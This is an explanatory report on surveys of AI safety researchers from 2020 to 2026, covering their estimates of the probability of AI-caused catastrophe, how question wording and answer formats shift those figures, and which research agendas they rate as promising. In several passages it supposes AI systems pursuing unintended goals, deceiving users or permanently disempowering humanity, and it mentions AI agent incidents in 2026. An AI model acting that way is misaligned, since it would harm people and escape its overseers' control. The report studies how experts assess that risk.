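# Surveys of AI safety researchers on the probability of catastrophe and the most promising research

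## What the surveys ask, and of whom

Since 2020 several groups have surveyed people who work on AI safety, the field of technical and governance research that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They asked how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, how they expect it to come about, and which research they would back to prevent it. No such catastrophe has happened, so respondents have no past cases to count and must rely on judgment. The surveys collect these judgments in a form that allows comparison.

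Most of the surveys concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Some researchers worry mainly about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Others worry more about people using AI to wage war or seize power permanently. Most of the evidence comes from five surveys, dated August 2020 to February 2026.

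### Three kinds of question

Respondents to a probability question give one number, the chance that things go badly wrong. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, put two such questions to about 117 people. The first was about the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. The second was about the chance of the same outcome because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended.

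A scenario question is about the causes of a catastrophe, not its probability. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to suppose that AI had already brought about an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been the cause. One of the five was a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI. One of the three researchers explained in the discussion under their June 2021 write-up, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, that they wanted to learn only what respondents thought had gone wrong and had deliberately left out interventions.

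*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covers research priorities. Specialists rated how far they agreed with two statements about each of 105 areas of technical research. The first was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey defined "severe harm" as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. This threshold is far below extinction, so a high rating need not reflect any belief about existential catastrophe.

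Questions about priorities vary more than the other kinds. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, had alignment researchers rate how promising they found various research directions. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Respondents could rate every direction very promising. Questions about how to divide funding force a trade-off, because money given to one project is unavailable to the others. The team made this point about its own questions in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, where it compared its results on charitable causes with those of an earlier study that had asked how much funding each cause should get.

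A marginal question is narrower still, concerning only whether a field should get more or less than it has now. The Summit organisers used this form when they asked about resources. A researcher could think that one line of work deserves the largest share of all safety funding but that its current share is too large. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, told respondents in a footnote that the item was about where the next dollar does most good, regardless of an area's overall importance. Their July 2026 polls are newer than the Summit survey, but small. A panel of 14 had answered when the polls opened to the public, and the poll organisers promised a later report comparing the panel with everyone else.

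A respondent's answer to one kind of question implies little about their answers to the others. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can agree with someone who puts it at 60% about the most likely cause. A researcher may also consider a scenario the most likely cause of catastrophe without knowing of any research that would make it less likely.

### Why people run these surveys

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted their survey to guide further study. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the original accounts of how AI might destroy humanity's prospects. Critics had since attacked those accounts, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and not peer reviewed. Working out a scenario properly takes a long time, so it helps to know first which ones leading researchers find plausible. The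 three also reasoned that prominent researchers' views shape those of the rest of the field, so it was worth publishing the whole spread of opinion.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, designed it with funders in mind. Several good overviews of technical safety research already existed, but none ranked the directions against one another. Earlier expert surveys had covered either governance practices or attitudes to AI safety as a whole. The team argued that without a ranking, money and newcomers tend to go to the most visible laboratories and the fashionable methods, perhaps at the expense of less publicised work that would achieve more. The question about progress specified $10 million and two years because a foundation might face a decision on that scale. The team acknowledged that these limits put slow or very expensive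 research at a disadvantage.

The other surveys had more varied origins. Bensinger had been considering one for a while, and went ahead after an online argument in which he criticised an analysis that gave a class of AI risk scenarios a low probability. The Summit organisers ran theirs after hearing disagreements about how the safety community was dividing its resources. AE Studio, the company where Berg and colleagues work, wanted to describe alignment researchers as a population, so its questionnaire covered personality, moral outlook and politics as well as research. It also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. AE Studio has a stake in the subject because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, and its team disclosed that these would probably fall among the theoretical approaches in their list.

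### Reading the numbers

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. If a researcher has a 20% credence in a catastrophe this century, and thinks there is a 25% chance that war would be the cause if one occurred, the 25% is a conditional probability, called the scenario share of war. The share alone doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe through war is. That credence is the product of the two numbers, 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%.

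Organisers usually summarise respondents' credences with a median or a mean. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median (the middle answer) is 10%, but the mean is 27% because the one very high answer raises it. When a sample is skewed like this, with most answers low and a few very high, reporting the mean instead of the median can more than double the headline figure. The interquartile range shows the spread of the middle half of the answers, here 10% to 20%, so it leaves out the 90% answer.

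The median answers to a scenario question also need not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives a different scenario 80% and each of the other two 10%. The median for every scenario is then 10%, and the three medians sum to 30%. Someone who saw only the medians would think that nobody favours any scenario, when each person strongly favours one.

Most of the surveys measure opinions other than probabilities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". O'Brien and colleagues scored these answers from 1 to 5 and averaged them, so a mean of 4 corresponds to "agree". An average can hide disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 3 average 4.25, but so do ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 2, where one person disagrees. The Summit's scale for resources runs from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), and zero means no change.

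The sampling frame is the list or channel through which a survey finds its respondents. The IAPS survey's frame was mainly a list of authors of key papers in each research area and came to 515 people. AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents through an open post on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place. The response rate is the number of people who replied divided by the number invited. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people and 75 replied, a rate of 56%. AE Studio's response rate cannot be calculated because an open post has no list of invitees.

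### The research agendas

An agenda is a line of research with a common method or aim. Four come up repeatedly in the surveys.

Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, for example whether it could help someone build a chemical weapon or whether it deceives its users. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out how it represents things and why it produces a given output. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. One such method is debate, in which two models criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Alignment theory is the search for general principles or proofs, such as a mathematical guarantee that a system will stay within certain limits, or an account of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

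Research categories differ between surveys. Berg and colleagues counted corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown, among the theoretical approaches. O'Brien and colleagues had one category for theoretical foundations and provable safety, and another for the general understanding of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Low ratings for "theory" in both surveys would therefore not refer to the same body of work.

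### Safety researchers, machine-learning researchers and forecasters

In this report, a safety researcher is someone who does technical or governance research aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Each organiser defined the group differently. Bensinger sought out people who research long-term AI risk, and let them tick whether they had done a lot of technical safety work, a lot of governance or strategy work, or both. The IAPS list included people who had written about privacy and fairness, some of whom might not describe themselves as safety researchers.

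Machine-learning researchers are a much larger group than AI safety researchers, and most of them work on something else. The best-known survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for which the research project AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led all four rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The respondents are experts in building or studying AI systems, but a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, pointed out that "expert" did not mean any special knowledge of risk, and that very few of the respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

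The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year project that surveys superforecasters, experts and the general public. Superforecasters are the professional forecasters with the best records of accurate predictions on many subjects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the experts as a mix of computer scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute reports the three groups' results separately, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

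The press is less careful about identifying who was surveyed. Gizmodo headlined its article on a mixed forecasting panel *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, without specifying the experts' profession. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions the AI Impacts survey right after effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has taken up AI risk as a cause. A hurried reader could conclude that the respondents belonged to the movement, but AI Impacts chose them for their publications. The groups do overlap, since a safety researcher who publishes at a large machine-learning conference can receive an AI Impacts invitation. But "AI experts think" can refer to any of these groups, so the phrase is of little use unless the reader knows which one was surveyed.

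### The five main surveys

All five surveys in the table set out to reach people who work on AI safety or on closely related technical problems.

| Survey | Date | Whom the organisers approached | Replies | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survey (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett) | August 2020; published June 2021 | 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations | 75 | Scenario |
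| Bensinger survey | May 2021 | About 117 people working on long-term AI risk, most of them at six organisations | 44 | Probability |
| AE Studio survey | Published May 2024 | Alignment researchers, through an open post on LessWrong | About 125 | Priorities: how promising each direction is |
| IAPS survey | December 2024 to March 2025; published May 2025 | 515 researchers, chiefly authors of key papers | 53 | Priorities: importance and tractability |
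| Summit survey | February 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 who agreed to publication | Probability; priorities at the margin |

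## The probabilities of catastrophe that safety researchers have given

In three of the five main surveys, respondents gave an overall probability of catastrophe. The median answers range from 10% to 30%, and in each of the three the mean is well above the median.

| Survey | What the question covered | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survey, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% | 0.1% and 100% |
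| Bensinger survey, May 2021, first question | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% | 2% and 98% |
| Bensinger survey, May 2021, second question | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% | 2% and 98% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, whatever the cause | 25% | 34% | 5% and 95% |

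### The scenarios survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a short write-up by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, leaves out the overall estimates. A member of the team had posted those estimates shortly before, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The question covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential.

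At least half of the respondents put the probability at 10% or lower. The full paper remained unpublished, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about it, reports that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The same people also answered two variants of the question. When it covered only the next 50 years, the median fell to 5% and the mean to 12%. The other variant supposed that people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) or the rationality community (which grew up around LessWrong) put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The median for this variant was 25% and the mean 32%. That mean is about nine percentage points higher than for the original question, which suggests that respondents, many of whom were judging the value of their own field, expected this work to lower the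 risk by somewhat more than a quarter.

### The Bensinger survey

In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked two questions about how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second.

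The notes to the survey set a very high standard for "enough" in the first question. Respondents were to picture ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work on safety for what they experience as 200 years and finish well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Someone who thought catastrophe was likely even after such an effort would give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second.

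Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first, and five gave a lower one. One person who answered 26% and 66% explained that the builders of advanced AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, had in mind dangers other than misalignment that technical research could also fix.

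Bensinger published the individual answers without names. On the first question, 16 of the 43 answered 10% or less and 11 answered 50% or more. On the second, 9 answered 10% or less and 18 answered 50% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50% on the first question and from 15% to 63% on the second. The most optimistic respondent gave about 2% to both but thought it 94% likely that humans would build AGI, so the low figures did not come from doubt that it would happen. A respondent at the other extreme gave 98% and 96%.

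Answers also varied by employer. In the forum discussion, Bensinger put the median answer to the second question at 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff, based on only five and six respondents, respectively.

Many respondents added that their figures were uncertain or unstable, or might change with more thought. The 44th respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second.

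### Bensinger's failed forecast

During the online argument that prompted the survey, Bensinger had quoted a forecast he had worked out in 2017 with a researcher from outside MIRI. It concerned safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He expected at least 80% of them to give a probability above 10% that the future would permanently lose much of its value because researchers failed to solve some technical safety problem. He considered this reasonably close to his first survey question.

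Nineteen respondents named one of these organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers. None named DeepMind. Eleven of the 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10%, as did 10 of the 15 technical researchers (67%). Bensinger thought that the field had probably changed since 2017 and that this explained at least part of the gap between his claim and the result. He also wrote that the result cast some doubt on his original claim, and that he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

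The individual answers make the miss look smaller. Of the eight researchers who did not give more than 10%, five gave exactly 10%. If the forecast had been worded "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 researchers (84%) would have counted, and it would have come true. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10%, the forecast's threshold, is one of the most popular. The forecast failed as worded, but the gap between 58% and 80% is poor evidence that researchers were much more optimistic than Bensinger had believed.

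At least two readers expected lower probabilities than the survey found. A few days before releasing the results, Bensinger had published the questions in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* and invited readers to forecast the answers. In the forum discussion, one reader recalled predicting a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the first question, against actual figures of 20% and 30%. Another, who kept a database of published estimates, had also guessed much too low, and ranked the survey's results about fourth highest among roughly 15 estimates. This commenter warned that most of the estimates in the database were not directly comparable, since some covered only the next century or only one kind of catastrophe. The ranking was still surprising, because most of the earlier figures came from people at the organisations Bensinger had approached.

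Bensinger suspected that optimists had been more willing to publish numbers. He argued that researchers who call the risk small but worth attention sound sober, while those who call it likely sound like cranks and may also worry about causing a panic. One commenter remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% in the August 2020 survey while expecting respected colleagues to say 10%. If that were the whole explanation, anonymous surveys should produce high figures, but the database's maintainer replied that three earlier ones, including the August 2020 survey, had all produced lower averages than Bensinger's on somewhat similar questions.

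### The Summit survey

The Summit attendees most often gave answers between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nine of the 59 attendees (15%) gave 70% or more.

The question did not mention AI, and one attendee expected most of the danger to come from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some attendees regarded very differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. The median of 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone,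 and it may include some outcomes that are not existential catastrophes.

The organisers also asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, defining AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). Differences in expected dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of r). Even this weak correlation could be due to chance, because with only 59 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

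### Two smaller or less public surveys

In October and November 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* invited 229 people who knew the field well, and 107 replied, more than in any of the three surveys above. The think tank Rethink Priorities ran the survey, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. Among other things, it asked how high respondents believed the risk of existential catastrophe from AI to be. The public announcement contains no results. A summary is in a shared folder, and Rethink Priorities expects its readers to follow a policy on sharing the information.

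Conjecture (2023), a London company that works on AI safety, polled its employees in April 2023 and received 23 replies. The median probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 70%. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median rose to 80%. Nobody gave a probability below 10% for either question. The means, 59% and 71%, were below the medians, so here a minority of relatively optimistic people pulled the average down. The questions specified no time frame, though Maris Sala, who ran the poll, suspected that colleagues were thinking of roughly this century. Answers from 23 colleagues at one company are weak evidence about the field, but a survey that happened to reach many of them would report a much higher average than one that didn't.

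### Why the medians do not form a trend

The medians were 10% in 2020, 20% and 30% in 2021, and 25% in 2026. These figures do not necessarily mean that safety researchers became much more worried and then slightly less so.

However, the first two surveys were only nine months apart, and their organisers approached several of the same organisations. If the difference between the medians reflected a change in opinion, the typical researcher's estimate would have doubled or tripled in those nine months. The 2020 question also covered misuse and war as well as misalignment, so it should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's second question, but the answers were lower. In the forum discussion, Bensinger and a member of the 2020 team attributed the gap to some mixture of wording, the choice of respondents and chance.

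The Summit question differs from both. It stopped at 2100, which would tend to lower the answers, just as the 50-year limit halved the median in 2020. It also allowed causes other than AI, which would tend to raise them. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

The surveys also reached different people, so the median can change from one to the next even if nobody has changed their mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed a broader population of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Medians among safety researchers could also differ if one survey reached mostly specialists in misalignment and the next mostly people in policy.

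Small samples also add uncertainty. The 43 people who gave Bensinger single figures were not a random sample of all safety researchers, but even if they had been, a 95% interval for the median would run from about 10% to 25% on the first question and from about 20% to 50% on the second. The Summit's 25% is within both intervals, and the 10% from 2020 is at the lower end of the first.

Measuring a trend would require asking the same kind of people the same question several times. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed machine-learning researchers, but there is no equivalent series for safety researchers. Bensinger told a reader that his survey was a one-off. The Summit attendees answered in February 2026, before the AI agent incidents and training pauses of July to September that year, and their estimates may have risen or fallen since.

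### How far researchers disagree

Safety researchers disagreed widely across the surveys. In 2020, 2021 and 2026, some respondents thought catastrophe unlikely and others thought it nearly certain, although the questions and the people differed. Even the middle half of the Summit answers ranged from about one in seven to one in two. A figure of 25% does not represent the view of safety researchers as a group, because many of them would consider it far too high or far too low.

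Few answers were close to zero. The lowest was about 2% in Bensinger's survey and 5% in the Summit's. But people who think the risk is negligible seldom choose to work on it, so very low answers would probably be rare among safety researchers whatever the true risk.

Some of the spread may come from respondents reporting different kinds of probability. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested asking each person for both their "inside view", the probability that their own reasoning leads to, and their probability after allowing for everything else they know, including that well-informed colleagues disagree. The commenter expected the second set of numbers to vary less. None of these surveys asked for both numbers.

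## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two safety researchers who expect the same future can give different probabilities of catastrophe if they disagree about what counts as one. The three main surveys that produced overall probabilities each defined catastrophe differently.

The 2020 scenarios survey counted any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have prevented. It used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which is the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bensinger's survey counted a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and the Summit's counted human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

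### Three hard cases

The definitions agree about a misaligned AI that kills everyone in 2060. They come apart on less familiar futures.

| Case | Scenarios survey, 2020 | Bensinger survey, 2021 | Summit survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented | Counts, if it causes extinction or a permanent loss of potential | First question: counts if more technical safety research would have prevented it. Second question: does not count on a natural reading | Counts, if people die out or permanently lose power |
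| A good future that falls far short of the best | Counts, if better decisions about AI would have avoided the shortfall | Counts, if the shortfall is drastic and has the cause named in the question | Does not count, if people remain in charge |
| Humans succeeded by AIs that keep human values | Probably does not count | Does not count, if the AIs' future is about as valuable | Counts if taken literally, but some attendees did not count it |

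A reader of the 2020 survey raised the case of a nuclear war in 2050 that causes an existential catastrophe because nobody has yet built an aligned AGI that would have stopped it. One of the survey's three researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Another reader objected that the question then combined harm from too much AI with harm from too little, although slowing AI down might prevent the first kind and speeding it up might prevent the second. The team answered that both kinds follow from human decisions about AI and that the survey was not about remedies. They guessed that few respondents had thought of the war case and that it therefore probably did little to distort the results.

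One of Bensinger's respondents gave 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, explaining that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures between people, such as those that could lead to nuclear war or severe climate change. Anyone who reads "technical AI safety research" this broadly will blame a lack of it for many disasters in which AI plays no part.

One respondent, who answered 20% to both of Bensinger's questions, found the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" ambiguous. It could describe a wonderful future that might have been even better, or the destruction of the world. The respondent would have given a higher probability for the first meaning and a lower one for the second, and chose 20% as a compromise. Bensinger's notes specify that the comparison is with a similar world that had made a huge effort on safety research, not one to which God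 had handed a perfect program. But respondents still have to decide how much better the world with more safety research would be.

The third case matters most for the Summit survey. Taken literally, "human extinction" includes a future in which people die out and leave the world to AIs that share their values. The 2020 definition concerns intelligent life originating on Earth, which would plausibly include such AIs, so this future might not count under it.

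### The puzzle of 2020 and 2021

The median answer to the 2020 question was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's second question, even though the 2020 question was broader. If a catastrophe happens because AI systems fail to do what their deployers intended, humanity could almost always have avoided it by handling AI differently, if only by not building the systems. A consistent person should therefore give at least as high a probability for the 2020 question as for Bensinger's.

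This reasoning has a minor flaw. One of Bensinger's respondents, who answered 15% and 50%, counted the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy them in a lasting way. No decision about AI would avoid that outcome, so it fits Bensinger's second question but not the 2020 definition. But this worry is too unusual to explain a threefold difference.

A member of the 2020 team suggested that the explanation was partly that some respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the clarifications, which people often skip. Bensinger's phrase was meant to be roughly equivalent to the 2020 one, but a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe. The rest could be due to chance and differences in who replied, including the larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's sample.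 The team member also repeated Bensinger's caution in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that some respondents knew he put a high probability on AI risk and may have leaned towards his view.

The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey explains only part of the gap. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. When Bensinger left out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer, the median answer to his second question was still 26%.

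Misreading is a plausible explanation, but it has to account for a large shift. Of the 43 people who gave Bensinger a single number, nine answered 10% or less to the second question. For the median to fall to 10%, a phrase would have had to lead another 13 people, more than a third of the remaining 34, to lower their answers to that level.

Bensinger noted that the surveys also differed in how respondents gave their answers. He had left a blank for a number, while the 2020 respondents chose from 33 options ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, so the list could have led respondents to think that low answers were normal. The middle option was 20%, whereas in an evenly spaced list from 0% to 100% it would have been 50%. Reaching 65% on Bensinger's screen required scrolling down three pages, although he doubted that the order of the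 options mattered much. Nobody chose any of the three smallest options, but including them could still have made 5% or 10% seem substantial.

Neither team gave both wordings, or both answer formats, to the same group of people, so we cannot separate the effects of wording, answer format and choice of respondents. The answer list is the explanation with the clearest mechanism, and it does not require any respondent to have misunderstood anything. The word "catastrophe" and the choice of respondents probably contributed too.

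### How safety researchers read the questions

A few of Bensinger's respondents gave a second number for a different reading of the same question. The largest difference was on the second question, where one respondent gave 50% on a loose reading and about 15% on the most plausible narrow one. This respondent thought that a near-optimal future might require advanced AI that does what people want. If so, a world that never develops such AI would fall short, and the loose reading would count that as a result of AI systems not doing what people want, even though nothing in that world is misaligned.

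Another respondent gave 56% after taking "not doing what the people deploying them wanted" to mean doing things that are bad for the future as a whole. The same respondent gave 38% for the literal meaning, which is different because some deployers may want bad things, and an AI that disobeyed them would be an improvement. A very pessimistic respondent gave 96% but expected many deployers not to care what happened. That figure dropped to 85% if a disaster resulting from such carelessness did not count as unintended.

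The first question was also open to interpretation. One person answered 15%, assuming that Bensinger's ten thousand imaginary researchers work for 200 years and then hand a blueprint to whoever is building AGI, who may ignore it. The same person's answer would be about 30% if the researchers spent the 200 years building the system themselves, because their work would then remove more of the danger and going without it would do more harm. A reader who answered the questions himself before the results came out raised his answer to the first question from 2.5% to 4% after reading the note that describes this effort. He added that such a large team would soon find that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and would take up moral philosophy and political science.

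Interpreting a question differently therefore changed individual answers by a tenth to more than two-thirds of their value, and not always in the same direction. These cases don't show how often this happens, because most respondents did not say how they had read the questions, and Bensinger noticed that people who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave substantive comments.

In the Summit survey, the problem was the word "disempowerment". One attendee took it to mean a future in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. This attendee would not have counted a future in which people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of those values, even if AIs made the decisions. Another found the term hard to define and asked how much control most people have over their time even today. A third thought giving up control was unlikely to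 end well under any method of alignment, which would make the distinction between disempowerment and extinction much less important.

If two attendees expect the same future, one who leaves out the benign handovers will give a lower figure than one who takes the words literally. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and much of that attendee's answer may have come from futures that some colleagues would have left out. The organisers did not ask for separate figures, so nobody can tell how much such futures contributed to the median.

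### Random assignment among machine-learning researchers

A survey provides better evidence on wording if it is large enough to assign people different versions of a question at random. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance allows, the wording is the cause. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report such a test in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

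| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

Adding a time limit lowered the answers, as it should, but naming a cause did not. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end in extinction, so the second question should have produced lower answers than the first. Instead, they were four percentage points higher. With groups of this size, that difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), but there is no sign of a drop. In the 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers, answers were also higher for the question that specified how things go wrong. Psychologists call one version of this error the conjunction fallacy,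 in which a more detailed story seems more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

The format of the question also mattered. All respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38% gave the worst category 10% or more, although it is at least as broad as extinction and the question assumed that such AI would arrive. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may have less left for the last one than they would give extinction if asked about it alone.

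Questions about dates were far more sensitive. Respondents who named the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a combined answer of 17 years, while the answers of those who estimated the probability for fixed periods implied 34 years. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date with a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly identical. Some changes made little or no difference. Half of the respondents who said how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models, and their answers did not detectably differ from the other half's.

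AI Impacts emphasises how similar the answers to the extinction questions were. Three of the four questions had a median of 5%, and the one about losing control had a median of 10%. This is good evidence that the typical respondent will give a probability of at least 5% however the question is worded. But surveys that word the question differently are hard to compare, because the median doubled between questions that differed by only a few words.

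### Conditions that change the question

The assumptions built into a question can make a larger difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked for the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer afterwards was 70%.

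This audience had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for the book, so a high figure is not surprising. But asking about the risk if nobody holds AI back would raise the answer in any group that expects governments or companies to intervene. Someone who thinks the risk is 70% if nobody holds AI back and 10% if somebody does, and who considers both cases equally likely, would answer 70% to that question and 40% to a question about the overall risk.

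Reports of a survey can also leave out a question's qualifications. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panellists predicted what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert predicted 23%. The report originally gave this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after a reader objected. The two figures can differ, because a panellist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario could also be certain that most of them would not.

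### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London put an open question to people who had posted papers on AI between 2020 and early 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for a probability. They invited 99,516 authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They then sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer.

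Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers think of AI more as a normal technology than as a potential superintelligence. They present the result as a corrective to the attention extinction receives.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Alignment and control were counted separately, with 4.0% of the answers, as was disempowerment, with 1.0%. A safety researcher might combine all three categories, which would cover at most 8.4% of the answers, since an answer could belong to more than one. The combined group would still be a small minority, though among the larger groups on the list.

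A question about concern measures something other than probability. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other item. In the same survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

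The London survey therefore counts against the claim that extinction is what AI researchers mainly worry about, but it does not refute the probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the probability questions, arguing that treating researchers as forecasters hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. However, their own open question about people's single greatest worry does not measure how seriously they take their second or third.

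### Very small probabilities

People find it hard to express small chances as percentages. Someone who considers a disaster very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because these look like small numbers, without considering 0.001%. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on college graduates in connection with its 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks. According to Grace and colleagues, different ways of asking about the existential risk from AI produced estimates that differed by a factor of almost a million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other improbable events.

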